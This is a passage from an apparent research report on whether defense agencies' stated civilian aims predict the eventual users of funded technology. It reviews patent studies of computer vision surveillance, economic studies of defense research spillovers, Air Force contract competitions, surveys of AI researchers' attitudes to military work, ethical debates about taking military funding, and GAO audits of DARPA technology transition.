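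A citation is still weak evidence of use. The patent's owner may never build the invention, and a lawyer or patent examiner may have added the citation only as background. Many uses also leave no citation. A police bomb squad that buys a PackBot does not file a patent, and neither does a researcher who downloads free language software. Governments can keep weapons patents secret, which hides military uses in particular. A patent mainly shows that somebody saw a possible application, and it would not count as deployment under the rules used for the cases.

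### Computer vision and the surveillance of people

The largest study of this kind covers computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images and video. In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues (2023) collected more than 19,000 papers that the field's leading conference published between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. A manual check found that over 99 percent of the recorded citations were real, but that about a fifth of all citations were missing from the records. The final article appeared in 2025, and its press release (Nature, 2025) gave the same headline figures.

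Six people, some from outside the field, first read 100 papers and 100 patents line by line, including the pictures, and noted what kind of data each technology was meant to extract. If a document fitted several categories, they recorded the one closest to the human body. For half of the documents, more than one person did the coding, and they discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus.

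| What the technology extracts data about | Papers | Patents |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the body, such as faces or eyes | 35% | 27% |
| Whole bodies, such as people walking or shopping | 36% | 38% |
| Places where people live, work or travel | 18% | 16% |
| Other personal information, such as tastes or location | 1% | 5% |
| Unspecified "objects", "images" or "text" | 9% | 13% |
| Only things unrelated to people | 1% | 1% |

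By this count, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people.

The team could not read all 23,000 patents this way, so it searched them by computer for about 60 words that its coders had come to associate with surveillance, such as "pedestrian", "facial" and "prison". A patent containing any of these words counted as a surveillance patent. Among papers cited by any patent, the share cited by a surveillance patent rose from 50 percent for 1990s papers to 79 percent for 2010s papers. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents grew more than fivefold, from roughly 330 to 1,840. Much of that growth reflects more patenting in general, because the number of papers with any patent citation also rose, from 664 to 2,327.

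Kalluri and colleagues also found that the pattern was widespread, not confined to a few institutions. At 74 percent of institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, surveillance patents had cited most of those papers. The same was true of 83 percent of countries.

The word search probably counts too many patents. The list includes "hand", "face", "office", "street" and "recommend", and a long patent is counted if one of the listed words appears anywhere in it. The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often refers to saving data. A patent on a fruit-picking robot could still be counted because it compares the gripper to a human hand. If patents became longer over the three decades, more of them would also contain a listed word by chance. The researchers consider their figures a lower bound because, for some patents, their software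 could read only the abstract, and because vague wording can hide an interest in people. These reasons are sensible, but the breadth of the word list seems likely to matter more.

The study's definition of surveillance is also much wider than the everyday one, covering any gathering of data that can be connected to other people. A car that detects pedestrians to avoid hitting them therefore counts as surveillance, as does a camera that follows protesters. The study does not separate military users from shops, hospitals or police forces, so its 79 percent figure does not measure how much of the research reached armed forces.

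### When "objects" include people

The close reading also found that many authors wrote about "objects" when their systems also dealt with people, which matters for anyone who codes stated aims. One paper explicitly used the term for "both interactional objects and human body parts". Another described a better way to classify objects and never mentioned people in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure included "person" and "person sitting". A third did not mention people in its text or figures, though its test images showed pedestrians on a sidewalk.

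Kalluri and colleagues describe calling people "objects" as obfuscating. But "object" may simply be the accurate technical term, because the same algorithm can often find a dog, a truck or a person. Either way, someone who searched these papers for the word "people" would have concluded that they had nothing to do with surveillance.

The same could happen with a funder's launch documents. A call for proposals on "object recognition in cluttered scenes" doesn't mention a user or target, but the test data might consist entirely of aerial pictures of vehicles. Tests can therefore reveal more about possible uses than the announcement does, as with the terrorism category in LORELEI's tests.

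The researchers did not sort the papers by funder, so their results don't show whether defense-funded papers led to surveillance patents more often than other papers did.

### AI and weapons patents in Europe

An older patent study that looked specifically for military use found almost none. In *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?*, Schmid, Riebe and Reuter (2022) collected 5,365 patents that EU member states published between January 2008 and June 2018. Some belonged to a patent class for AI methods such as neural networks, and the rest to the two classes for weapons and ammunition. Only 724 of the patents cited other patents, and none of their 2,438 citations connected an AI patent with a weapons patent.

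The team then looked at German patents by company instead of by class, since an arms maker may also patent civilian inventions. It found three pairs in which a civilian organization's AI patent cited a defense company, and one in which a defense company, Airbus, cited another, Lockheed Martin. Weapons makers mostly cited themselves. Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms company, did so 231 times.

Schmid and colleagues overstate their evidence when they conclude that it contradicts the common claim that AI passes easily from civilian to military industry. The weapons classes cover things like guns, missiles and ammunition, so software that picks targets out of drone video or plans an army's supply routes could easily be in some other class. The AI class is also narrow, and Schmid and colleagues acknowledge that firms may keep military inventions secret or protect software in other ways.

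The data also end in mid-2018, before language models became widely useful and before the full-scale war in Ukraine. No study seems to have repeated the count with newer patents. The result is best read as showing how little AI the European arms industry openly patented in the 2010s.

The two patent studies differ mostly because they counted different things. One counted any patent containing a word like "street" as surveillance and found surveillance nearly everywhere, while the other counted only patents in a weapons class and found no transfer. A patent study of DARPA's programs could produce either result, depending on how it defined military use.

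### Does defense money lead to private research?

Economists have studied what happens to civilian industry when a government spends more on military research. Critics have long argued that such spending does little for civilian industry, because secrecy keeps the results from civilian firms and defense projects hire engineers who would otherwise work for those firms. Defenders point to successes such as jet engines, computers and the internet.

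In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen tested whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research after the government funds research in their industry. They used data on 26 industries in the wealthy countries of the OECD over 23 years, and records of French firms from 1980 to 2015.

A government may choose to fund an industry that is already growing, so public and private spending could rise together without one causing the other. To avoid this problem, the economists used only the changes in public spending that came from national defense budgets. These budgets rise and fall with wars, elections and terrorist attacks, which have little to do with the prospects of a particular industry. But they affect industries very unequally. When a country rearms, its aerospace industry receives much more research money, and its textile industry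 hardly any.

The economists calculated how much defense research money each industry would have received if its share of the national total had stayed fixed. If private research repeatedly rises more in aerospace than in textiles after military buildups across countries, the defense money is the likely cause.

In the 2020 revision of the paper, the preferred estimate is that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research leads companies to increase their own research spending by about 5.2 percent (an elasticity of 0.518). For the US aerospace industry in 2002, the economists estimate that about $3.0 billion of defense research led to another $1.9 billion of private research, or 64 cents per dollar of defense research.

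They also found effects across borders. For example, more public money for the American chemical industry seems to lead German chemical companies to do more research too.

Defense research had a small positive effect on productivity, meaning how much an industry produces with a given amount of labor, equipment and materials. If defense research rose by one percentage point as a share of the value an industry adds, the industry's productivity growth would rise from, say, 0.98 to 1.06 percent a year. American defense research increased by a third after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the economists estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points to the country's annual productivity growth. The French data also suggest a positive effect, but the more rigorous estimate from those data is too imprecise to add much. The journal version (2025) uses the same method.

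This is good evidence against the claim that military research merely takes engineers away from private research. It is weaker evidence about civilian use, because "private" describes who paid for the research, not who used the result. An aerospace company's own spending counts as private whether it goes toward a better missile or a quieter airliner. The study also does not compare defense research with other public research, and Moretti and colleagues warn that their results do not show that defense spending is the best way to encourage innovation.

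### Air Force contracts with and without a set topic

The fourth study comes closest to an experiment on what a funder asks for in a call for proposals. The US Air Force's Small Business Innovation Research program pays small firms to develop new technology. The Air Force traditionally asked for very specific things, such as a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In 2018 it added open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. It encouraged firms to adapt something they were already developing for private customers.

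*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compares firms that narrowly won with firms that narrowly lost in the two kinds of competition. Comparing all winners with all losers would exaggerate the effect of an award, because winners are usually better firms to begin with. In both competitions, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available money determined how many could win, so firms just above the award line are very similar to firms just below it. If those above the line do better in later years, the award is probably the reason.

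The main sample consists of 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won such an award. The researchers gave the most weight to firms near the line and followed all the firms until January 2023. In the table, an effect of ten points means the award raised a firm's chance of the outcome by ten percentage points.

| Later outcome | Average for all applicants | Effect of an open award | Effect of an award on a set topic |
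|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside the program | 16.6% | +11.4 points | −8.6 points |
| Venture capital | 9.2% | +11.8 points | −0.6 points |
| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 points | −8.7 points |
| More than one further small-business award | 3.1% | −0.7 points | +9.3 points |

An open award made all three kinds of success more likely, even though it was worth only about $50,000, a third as much as an award on a set topic. Awards on set topics had no clear benefit, except that their winners tended to win more awards from the same program, a result that is only weakly significant.

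The exact sizes are uncertain. For military contracts, the gap between the two kinds of award is 20 points, but could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 39. The results were similar when the researchers compared only the two firms on each side of the line. When they included repeat applicants and applications going back to 2003, the effect of an open award on military contracts fell to about 7 points.

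The open competitions also attracted younger firms and more firms from places like Silicon Valley, which might have explained their success. But among 507 firms that had applied for set topics before trying an open competition, the researchers found that winning an open award raised the chance of a later military contract by 16 percentage points. So the open call itself seems to have mattered, not just the kind of firm that applied.

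These results suggest that a commercial aim cannot be relied on to keep a technology away from the armed forces. The firms in the open competitions were developing products for private markets, and the award made them more likely both to raise private money and to sell to the military. The advantage of open awards in winning military contracts was even larger among firms outside the aerospace and defense industry. The Potomac study of DARPA's 1991 programs provided tentative evidence of the same pattern from far fewer cases.

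The Air Force ran both competitions to find technology it could use, so an open award does not make a technology civilian. One of the best-known winners of an open award is Anduril, which makes weapons and military software. Its first government contract was an open award in 2019, and by the end of 2023 it had obtained at least $756 million in military contracts. Venture capital is also a poor measure of civilian use, because military companies such as Anduril raise it too.

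Howell and colleagues matched later contracts to awards by firm, so those contracts also may not involve the technology that won the award. Aevum, a rocket company, won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract that September. Two months is hardly long enough for the first project to have produced the rocket, so in the terms used for the cases, this is a link through the same company and not through the program's own results.

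Two of the four researchers also had ties to the Pentagon. Jason Rathje worked for the Air Force, and Sabrina Howell held an unpaid government position to do the study. An arrangement like this was probably unavoidable because the Air Force never publishes the scores or the names of the losing firms.

### The data set that is missing

No published data set appears to compare what funders said at launch with who later used the results, though existing studies cover parts of that comparison. The Potomac team traced results but did not categorize funders' stated aims, and Widder and colleagues studied the wording of Pentagon grant calls without following what happened to the research.

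The four large studies supply only some of the missing evidence. The patent studies give a rough idea of where a field's research goes, whoever funds it. The study of defense budgets makes it likely that openly military money has commercial effects on average, not only in well-known cases like Siri. The Air Force study shows that the wording of a call for proposals can change later outcomes, but the wording it tested was about who chooses the topic. Nobody has compared similar projects that differed only in whether the funder promised a civilian benefit.

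A proper data set would follow every program from certain years, as the Potomac study did for one. One group of coders would classify each program's launch documents without knowing the outcomes, and a second group would look for users of the technology without knowing the stated aims.

The sample would also have to be large. Suppose that 60 percent of programs with civilian aims reach civilian users, compared with 50 percent of the others. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need almost 400 programs of each kind. The number and length of DARPA's programs suggest that it starts perhaps 50 to 80 a year. Even if half of them had civilian aims, filling the sample would take 10 to 16 years, and the last programs would then need up to 20 more years to reach users. Detecting a much larger difference, such as 80 percent against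 50, would take about 40 programs of each kind.

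## Why do defense agencies state civilian aims, and should researchers rely on them?

DARPA seldom explains why it cites disaster relief to justify one program and war to justify another, so outsiders have to infer its motives from what it does. It may sincerely hold the aims it states. It may also hope to win over Congress and the press, attract researchers who would refuse weapons work, or hold its tests in public. Several of these motives could apply to the same program.

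### Armed forces do relief work too

Armed forces fly supplies to earthquake zones, run field hospitals and evacuate injured people, so a defense agency has its own reasons to want rescue robots and faster triage.

The best evidence that DARPA is sincere about its civilian aims is that it has put more work into them than publicity alone would require. It consulted firefighters about the tasks in the Robotics Challenge, gave more points in the AI Cyber Challenge for repairing a flaw than for proving it existed, and devoted most of LORELEI's situation types to relief needs.

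A defense agency can be sincere about a civilian aim and still have other aims. A general who wants robots for earthquake response may also want them for combat. Gill Pratt acknowledged while running the Robotics Challenge that weapons might eventually use some of its technology.

### Support from Congress and the press

Congress has more often pushed defense agencies toward research with military purposes than toward civilian aims such as rescuing earthquake victims. It passed the Mansfield Amendment against research without a clear military purpose, and it steered the Technology Reinvestment Project toward military needs within two years. *Department of Everything*, a report in the archive of former Republican senator Tom Coburn, lists $6 billion of Pentagon research with "little or nothing to do with national defense" as a possible saving.

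DARPA's directors have generally talked to Congress about military strength. In March 2004, the month of the first desert race, Tether (2004) told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of Dr. Tony Tether* that the agency's special mission was to maintain technological superiority. DARPA's later budget requests for LORELEI and Memex also emphasized terrorism or intelligence more than the programs' launch documents had.

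The Technology Reinvestment Project is the main exception. Congress itself wrote civilian aims into the law just after the Cold War, when defense companies were laying people off. A civilian aim probably helps a program in Congress mainly at times like that.

The press is a more likely audience for the stated civilian aims. DARPA mentioned human trafficking in its press release on Memex but not in the call for proposals. It did not invent the aim for journalists, though, since investigators already wanted such a tool.

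### Recruiting researchers

Technology companies now lead much of AI research, and the Pentagon has to compete with them for people. The Nation quotes Mark Esper, then Secretary of the Army, as telling Congress in 2018 that success in future wars required "access to talent". If many of these people dislike weapons work, stating a civilian aim would make recruiting them easier.

Surveys suggest that many AI researchers object to weapons work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung et al., 2021) reports a fall 2019 survey of 524 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. Fifty-eight percent strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but only 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. Nearly a third said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organization decided to build such weapons. On a trust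 scale from 0 to 3, researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56.

For *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed 160 AI professionals at US companies about working for the Pentagon. Most felt neutral or positive about it in general, and fewer than a quarter felt negative. In an experiment, each person was then shown one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts and asked whether they would work on it. For a project to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, 86 percent were willing when the relief was in the United States and 81 percent when it was global. Only 42 percent were willing to work on headsets to make US soldiers more effective in battle.

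RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, found a similar pattern among 1,178 software engineers, according to CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship*.

| Survey | Response rate | Protective or support work | Lethal or battlefield work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 17% | 6% strongly oppose military logistics | 58% strongly oppose autonomous weapons |
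| Aiken and colleagues, 2020 | 4% | 86% willing to do US disaster relief | 42% willing to do a US battlefield project |
| RAND, 2020–2021 | 1.1% | Most comfortable with help in natural disasters | 71% uncomfortable with unsupervised lethal force |

The low response rates mean that people with strong views may be over- or underrepresented. In the CSET experiment, each version of the contract went to only 19 to 27 people. More importantly, the experiment compared a weather forecast with a combat headset, which are different technologies. It doesn't show how responses would change if an agency described the same robot as being for rescue or for combat, which is the choice a funder of dual-use research faces.

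All three surveys predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which may have changed many minds. No comparable survey of AI researchers seems to have appeared since. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) covers attitudes to several kinds of military AI, but among the general public in nine countries.

Civilian aims may also attract foreign teams. Nearly half of the teams in the Robotics Challenge finals came from abroad, and a contest for infantry robots would probably have drawn fewer foreign teams.

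None of this proves that DARPA chooses its aims to recruit researchers. Universities also accept openly military work. In 2019 the Air Force put $15 million into an AI center on MIT's main campus, where Air Force personnel work alongside students and professors. MIT's vice president for research defended the center as "service to the nation", and according to The Nation there was no serious campus debate about such partnerships.

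### Tests in public

Journalists, students and foreign engineers can watch a robot turn a valve in a mock power plant, but a realistic combat test might reveal what an army can't yet do. Researchers also want to publish their results, and respondents to the CSET survey named limits on publication among their reasons for avoiding Pentagon work.

DARPA can test technology in public even when its aim is military, as it did with its desert races, whose purpose was to replace drivers in supply convoys. A public test needs a task that gives away no secrets, and many military tasks meet that condition. But a civilian aim doesn't guarantee openness. The US government at first classed the Robotics Challenge's Atlas robot as a munition, and the Triage Challenge's teams may not share their training data. Foreign contacts can be a problem for researchers in Pentagon programs, whatever the program's aim.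 Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reported on plans to screen these researchers with AI.

The best-supported explanations are therefore that agencies sincerely hold their civilian aims and that stating them helps with recruitment. Both can be true, since an agency could want a rescue robot and also know that the word "rescue" attracts good engineers.

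### Battlefield uses in calls for basic research

The label "basic research" may reassure researchers much as a civilian aim does. Widder and colleagues examined how the Department of Defense uses the label in its calls for proposals. They downloaded 46,175 calls from the US government's grants website, narrowed them to the department's 9,292, and kept the 7,187 documents in PDF format.

There was too much text to read all of it closely, so the three researchers built a searchable database, grouped calls that reappeared from year to year, and used software to sort passages into 40 topics. They then chose documents to read in full, including DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

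Some of the calls for basic research named battlefield uses. One offered money for an "Internet of Battlefield Things", a network of connected military devices that would operate faster than people can. It also offered a path to more funding for applied work. The Pentagon wrote in its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship that fundamental research on neural activity could lead to brain-machine interfaces that integrate "warfighters and future AI agents".

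The fellowship's 2016 call described brain-machine interfaces as a way to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries. Later calls replaced that medical aim with AI. The change doesn't show what happened to the research funded under the earlier call, but a neuroscientist who applied for medical reasons might not have wanted to apply again.

Widder and colleagues also describe how a funder can use a call to steer research without asking for a weapon. The funder praises a method, points out one remaining problem and pays researchers to solve it. In a 2021 call, the funder praised the success of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, at games like chess and Go, but questioned whether it would work on "problems of practical interest". Researchers who solve this interesting technical puzzle also bring the Pentagon closer to a system that works in the field.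 Universities influenced the calls too, since techniques that had become fashionable there soon turned up in them.

Their moral argument starts from the common belief that basic research is done with no particular use in mind. A computer scientist who believes this can accept Pentagon money and regard any later weapon as someone else's responsibility. But the same scientist is more likely to get funding if the proposal serves the Pentagon's needs. The label "basic research" therefore lets researchers avoid the question of their own responsibility, which they would have to face if they worked on the weapon itself.

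The three researchers call their reading "indicative" and do not measure how common the pattern is, so battlefield language might appear in a tenth of basic research calls or in most of them. They also say they are less interested in attributing intentions to officials or academics than in tracing how the two groups' interests meet.

They did not interview the people who answered the calls, so the claim about moral shelter is an interpretation. The CSET survey gives it some support, because a majority said they would be more willing to work on a Pentagon project if the money were only for basic research. But some may simply have wanted more freedom to publish or choose their own questions.

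The Pentagon named these military uses in public, searchable funding calls, which is evidence against a charge of deceit. In a 2019 call, DARPA asked for technology to give the US military "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". A professor who reads such a call to the end knows what the funder wants. People who see only the civilian label, such as a graduate student who joins the project two years later, are the most likely to be misled.

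### Refusing the money

Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who spent most of his career at the Universities of Texas and Michigan, has refused all military funding since the late 1970s. He had been a conscientious objector during the Vietnam War and became a Quaker in 1975. As a graduate student at MIT, he worked on "cognitive maps", which let a robot use its sensor data to represent the space around it. DARPA paid for a further year of research. According to Mackenzie's *A Focus on Trust*, Kuipers then found that the only agencies interested in funding his work wanted it for cruise missiles.

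Kuipers would not take military funding even for harmless work. In an interview with Trinity News, an Irish student newspaper, he agreed that military agencies fund some "virtuous research". But he regards his refusal as a testimony, and "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful". Few people would notice that he had refused to work on missiles if he accepted military money for a rescue robot.

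Refusing all military money also has a practical advantage, because researchers who do so don't have to predict how each program will turn out. The outcome is difficult to determine even years later with the documents at hand.

The usual reply is that refusing defense funding doesn't change how the technology is used. Armed forces can read published research, whoever paid for it. An astrophysicist interviewed in Columbia Magazine's *Star Wars* said of work in public journals that "the military can take whatever it wants". Other people will also take a contract that one group refuses. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone video. The project continued, and the military contractor Palantir now has a central role in it. Other researchers also eventually provided DARPA with robots that map unknown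 spaces.

This reply is strong against anyone who expects one refusal to stop a weapon, but weaker against Kuipers, who wants to send a message and keep his own work out of war. By the same reasoning, if a project would go ahead just as well without a particular researcher, that researcher can't claim much credit for its civilian benefits either.

Refusing defense funding is harder for some researchers than for others. Kuipers found plenty of civilian projects and supervised 37 doctoral students. But a young roboticist who needs expensive machines may have fewer choices, especially at one of the 14 universities that, according to Responsible Statecraft, each received at least $100 million from the Pentagon in 2022.

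Refusing defense money is also different from pressing others to refuse it. In the 1980s many scientists boycotted the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. Jack Ruina, a former director of ARPA, had deep concerns about the plan's goals, but in *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* he urged "extreme caution in restraining university research".

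### The "implicated" researcher

The AI researchers Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) make a broader case for refusal in *The implicated scientist*. They borrow the scholar Michael Rothberg's idea of an "implicated subject", someone who helps to sustain a harmful system, or benefits from it, without controlling it or doing the harm directly. They argue that AI researchers are implicated in AI weapons in this way because they gain funding, salaries and status from a field that has grown up with military support.

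They don't mean this as an accusation. They advise researchers to avoid military money where they can, look for civilian grants, and organize with colleagues. They advise those who can't avoid it to examine how their work serves military agendas, and even to look for collective ways to sabotage those agendas. They accept that a tenured professor can risk more than a foreign student.

Their paper is a moral argument and contains no new data on what became of military research. Citing Widder and colleagues, they write that the category of basic research "serves the purpose" of creating a moral shelter, which comes closer to alleging intent than the original study did. The idea of implication is so broad that it helps little in judging a particular grant, since a researcher with purely civilian funding is also implicated if an army uses the results. But it does counter the claim that a scientist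 who never touches a weapon has nothing to think about.

### Defending a democracy

For some researchers, military use is a reason to accept defense funding. Nearly 90 percent of the software engineers in the RAND survey thought military force would be justified to defend the United States and its NATO allies against aggression (ExecutiveGov, 2022). When CSET asked for the most convincing reason to work on a Pentagon project, one respondent wrote "helping protect my country and its citizens".

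The argument is that if a democracy may defend itself, someone has to build the means to do so, and it is unfair to rely on that protection while leaving the work to others. The war in Ukraine has made this argument more concrete, because drones and ground robots have helped the country resist a larger invader.

The main objection is that a researcher can't choose the war. The same government may use a technology to defend an ally and to kill people in a country with which it is not at war. Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019), in *Epstein, Project Maven, and Some Reasons to Think*, cite an estimate that nearly 7,000 US drone strikes had killed between 8,000 and 12,000 people, including 700 to 1,800 civilians. New weapons can also start an arms race that leaves everyone less safe, a possibility that students should consider before taking a military job, according to Scientific American's *Should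 Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*

Defenders can reply that the same is true of soldiers and taxpayers, and that voters can change a government's policy. That is a reasonable answer for someone who broadly trusts the current government, but the technology may still be in use under the next one.

### Taking the money for basic or protective work

Many researchers take a middle position and accept military money for basic research or for work that protects people. The best argument for this position is that the benefits can be real. Prosecutors used Memex against traffickers, and developers got repairs from the AI Cyber Challenge. The Pentagon also pays for research too far from a product to interest companies. Nearly half of those who answered CSET's question about benefits saw a chance to influence the department from within.

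One objection is that the funding may instead influence the researchers. Bretl and colleagues point out that all funders, including civilian ones, try to change what researchers work on. In a National Science Foundation robotics program they admire, 22 percent of the collaborations were between people who had not written together before. They see no reason DARPA's money would have less effect.

A current dispute at the University of Michigan raises the same question. The university and Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, plan to build a $1.25 billion computing center. University leaders expect it to help medicine, clean energy and climate science. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs?*, argues that the partnership will instead draw professors and students toward questions that matter for nuclear weapons. The center doesn't exist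 yet, so neither prediction has been tested.

Bretl and colleagues also warn that research projects can improve a funder's reputation. A rescue robot is well suited to this because it lets an agency that develops weapons appear in the news as a helper of earthquake victims. Bretl and colleagues consider such publicity acceptable, even beneficial, when researchers share the funder's goals.

Only the middle position, accepting money solely for protective work, depends on the stated aim. Kuipers would refuse the money whatever the aim was, and someone who wants to strengthen the armed forces doesn't need a civilian one. A researcher who holds the middle position can usually trust the aim as a description of the next few years, since DARPA has tended to build its tests around it, but it is a much less reliable guide to who will use the results. Anyone who would regret the work if an army also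 used it should not rely on the stated aim alone when deciding whether to accept the money.

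## What decides the eventual use, if not the stated aim?

How a technology is used seems to depend more on whether a customer wants it and can pay for it than on its stated aim. GAO, Congress's audit agency, came close to this conclusion in 2015 when it examined why some DARPA programs reached military users and others did not. But customers often appear years after a program starts or lose interest before it ends, so an outsider cannot easily predict whether a technology will have one.

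### GAO's review of DARPA

GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (2015) tried to measure how often DARPA's results reached military users. It reviewed the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014, but could not calculate a transition rate because DARPA had defined and tracked outcomes inconsistently.

DARPA funded research on keeping barnacles and algae off ships' hulls. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) reported that DARPA counted the project as a transition because it had sent the work on for further development, while GAO counted it as a failure because the funding had ended. The Pentagon had no standard definition of transition, so DARPA could use its own.

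The auditors therefore drew ten programs at random, studied their documents and identified four factors behind success:

- military or commercial demand for the planned technology
- a link to a research area in which DARPA has a lasting interest
- cooperation with the organizations that might take over the result
- achievement of clearly defined technical goals

GAO considered the first two the most important, and they were generally visible when a program started. The other two appeared only after work began.

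A need becomes demand only when someone is ready to adopt the technology that meets it. Fire brigades could use a robot that shuts valves in a burning plant, but some of them must also be ready to take one. Defense One's *GAO* contrasted the Robotics Challenge, which might never give the Army or National Guard a rescue robot directly, with RadioMap, a DARPA program to help the military use radio frequencies more efficiently. The Pentagon had already made more efficient use a goal, and the Marine Corps was helping to test the system.

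Most technologies are still far from ready when a DARPA program ends, so it helps if DARPA stays interested in the field and a later program can continue the work. BBN's system for monitoring foreign television, for example, went through several DARPA programs.

GAO's four factors are plausible, but the evidence for them is thin. The auditors reviewed only ten programs, and they already knew how each had turned out when they looked for the causes. They also focused mainly on military users. They did not compare programs by stated aim, so the review can't show that demand predicts use better than the aim does.

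### The Pentagon's reply

GAO concluded that DARPA treated transition as a secondary priority. DARPA left the task to its program managers, gave them little training for it, and did not regularly assess their transition plans. DARPA also did not participate in most of the Pentagon's special transition programs because it found their requirements hard to meet within its short schedules.

Stephen Welby, who replied for the Pentagon, called transition a "key focus" for DARPA and objected that several findings "inaccurately characterize DARPA processes". The Pentagon partly agreed with GAO's recommendations to assess transition plans at regular reviews and to expand training, but rejected its recommendation to publish more technical data from completed programs.

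The Pentagon carried out none of GAO's recommendations. It told GAO in 2016 that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout each program and that training tailored to each program worked best. In June 2018 DARPA said it planned no further action, and GAO closed the recommendations as "not implemented". The third recommendation would probably have mattered most to civilians, because it was meant to help companies turn DARPA's results into products.

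DARPA can reasonably argue that if it funded only work that already had a customer, it would fund little that is really new. Robot taxis, for example, had no buyers waiting in 2004.

DARPA staff have since described the problem much as GAO did. At a question-and-answer session for applicants in December 2024, a speaker explained that a program manager has to line up the military requirements, the money and the future operators, which takes "a tremendous amount of energy and effort" (DARPA, 2024). The speaker expected "only one or two programs" to complete the transition, but did not say out of how many, and added that DARPA was trying to arrange more transitions at the agency level.

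### After the handover

A technology that transitions to a military user may still never be used. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) examined 20 Pentagon programs set up to get technology to military users, which had spent or committed about $7.9 billion over three years. The programs reported that between 56 and 86 percent of their projects had transitioned. But most programs stopped following a project around the time their own funding for it ended, so officials usually couldn't tell whether a technology they had handed to a weapons program ever became part of the weapon.

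The Navy was an exception. Its Future Naval Capabilities program had reported the highest transition rate, 86 percent, and a review board checked what happened to the products afterward. Of the 155 products that the program delivered to purchasing offices in fiscal years 2006 to 2011, 21 percent had reached the fleet, 35 percent were still with the purchasing offices, and 44 percent had failed to deploy. Excluding those still with the purchasing offices, only about a third had reached the fleet. The obstacles included users losing interest and a lack of money.

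GAO recommended that every transition program track its results this way. The Pentagon refused to require it because tracking hundreds of projects would take too much work, and GAO closed that recommendation as "not implemented" too.

Record-keeping has improved slowly since then. According to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026), three under secretaries of defense agreed in August 2022 that a transition could also mean handing a technology to industry or another government agency. Under this definition, a transfer to a hospital supplier or a disaster agency could count as a success. In 2024 the Pentagon set up a group to track transitions, and it was still working on this in August 2025. One official estimated that the Pentagon's data covered only 70 to 80 percent of the armed services' current technology projects.

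Recent success rates still depend heavily on the definition:

| Pentagon effort | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three prototyping programs, fiscal 2023 | Prototype handed to a service's established program | 42 of 50 projects (84%) |
| Defense Innovation Unit, fiscal 2016–2023 | Completed prototype that went into production | 51% |

The second figure comes from GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). A project that has reached production is closer to being used than one that has been handed over, which may explain much of the gap between the two figures, though the two efforts also fund different kinds of projects. In a 2015 review of a program for small, innovative firms, GAO found that half of 44 completed projects had transitioned, and that having a committed military user at the start helped.

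Information on civilian use is even poorer. Small firms that receive federal research awards must report at certain points what they have sold as a result. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (September 2026) found that firms had filed this information for fewer than half of their earlier awards.

### How many jobs the technology can do

The stated aim of an anti-ship missile program predicts its users almost perfectly, because such a missile is useful only to armed forces. In November 2015, the month of GAO's review, DARPA (2015) listed one among its recent and ongoing transitions and reported that it was working closely with the Navy to get the missile deployed.

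The more general a capability is, the less its stated aim predicts who will use it. A funder may cite disaster relief as the aim of robots that find their way through unknown buildings, or fighting human trafficking as the aim of software that finds names in millions of web pages, but many other users can adopt the same technology.

But even a general method usually needs expensive work for each new job. Self-driving cars that could follow city streets could not drive off-road for the Army, so DARPA started RACER. Trail of Bits had to build a new system to look for flaws in medical devices. The groups named in a stated civilian aim often can't pay for this work.

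### Who can pay

Fire and rescue services are a difficult market for robots. Total US government spending on fire services was $85.5 billion in 2024, according to *Government consumption expenditures and gross investments* (2025) in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database. Wages and other running costs accounted for $80.3 billion, according to FRED's *Government current expenditures* (2025). The difference of about $5.3 billion is roughly what fire services invested in buildings, vehicles and other lasting equipment.

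That money is split among 29,452 fire departments in the United States, 18,873 of them staffed entirely by volunteers, according to the National Volunteer Fire Council's *Volunteer Fire Service Fact Sheet* (2026). The average department would have about $180,000 a year for everything from a new roof to a new truck. A single Phantom, the humanoid robot that Foundation tested in Ukraine, costs $150,000. Big-city departments can spend far more than the average, but most departments have less. Fire trucks have also become much more expensive, according to CPSE's *Fire Department Leadership Perspectives on Apparatus Capital Purchasing* (2026), and a chief who must replace one is unlikely to buy an experimental robot first.

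The Pentagon requested nearly $180 billion for research, development and testing in fiscal year 2026, about 34 times what the country's fire services invest in a year. More than $40 billion of the request was for advanced components and prototypes. Purchases of finished equipment are budgeted separately. In July 2026, the Government Accountability Office put the planned cost of developing and buying the Pentagon's most expensive weapon programs at over $2.4 trillion, spread over many years.

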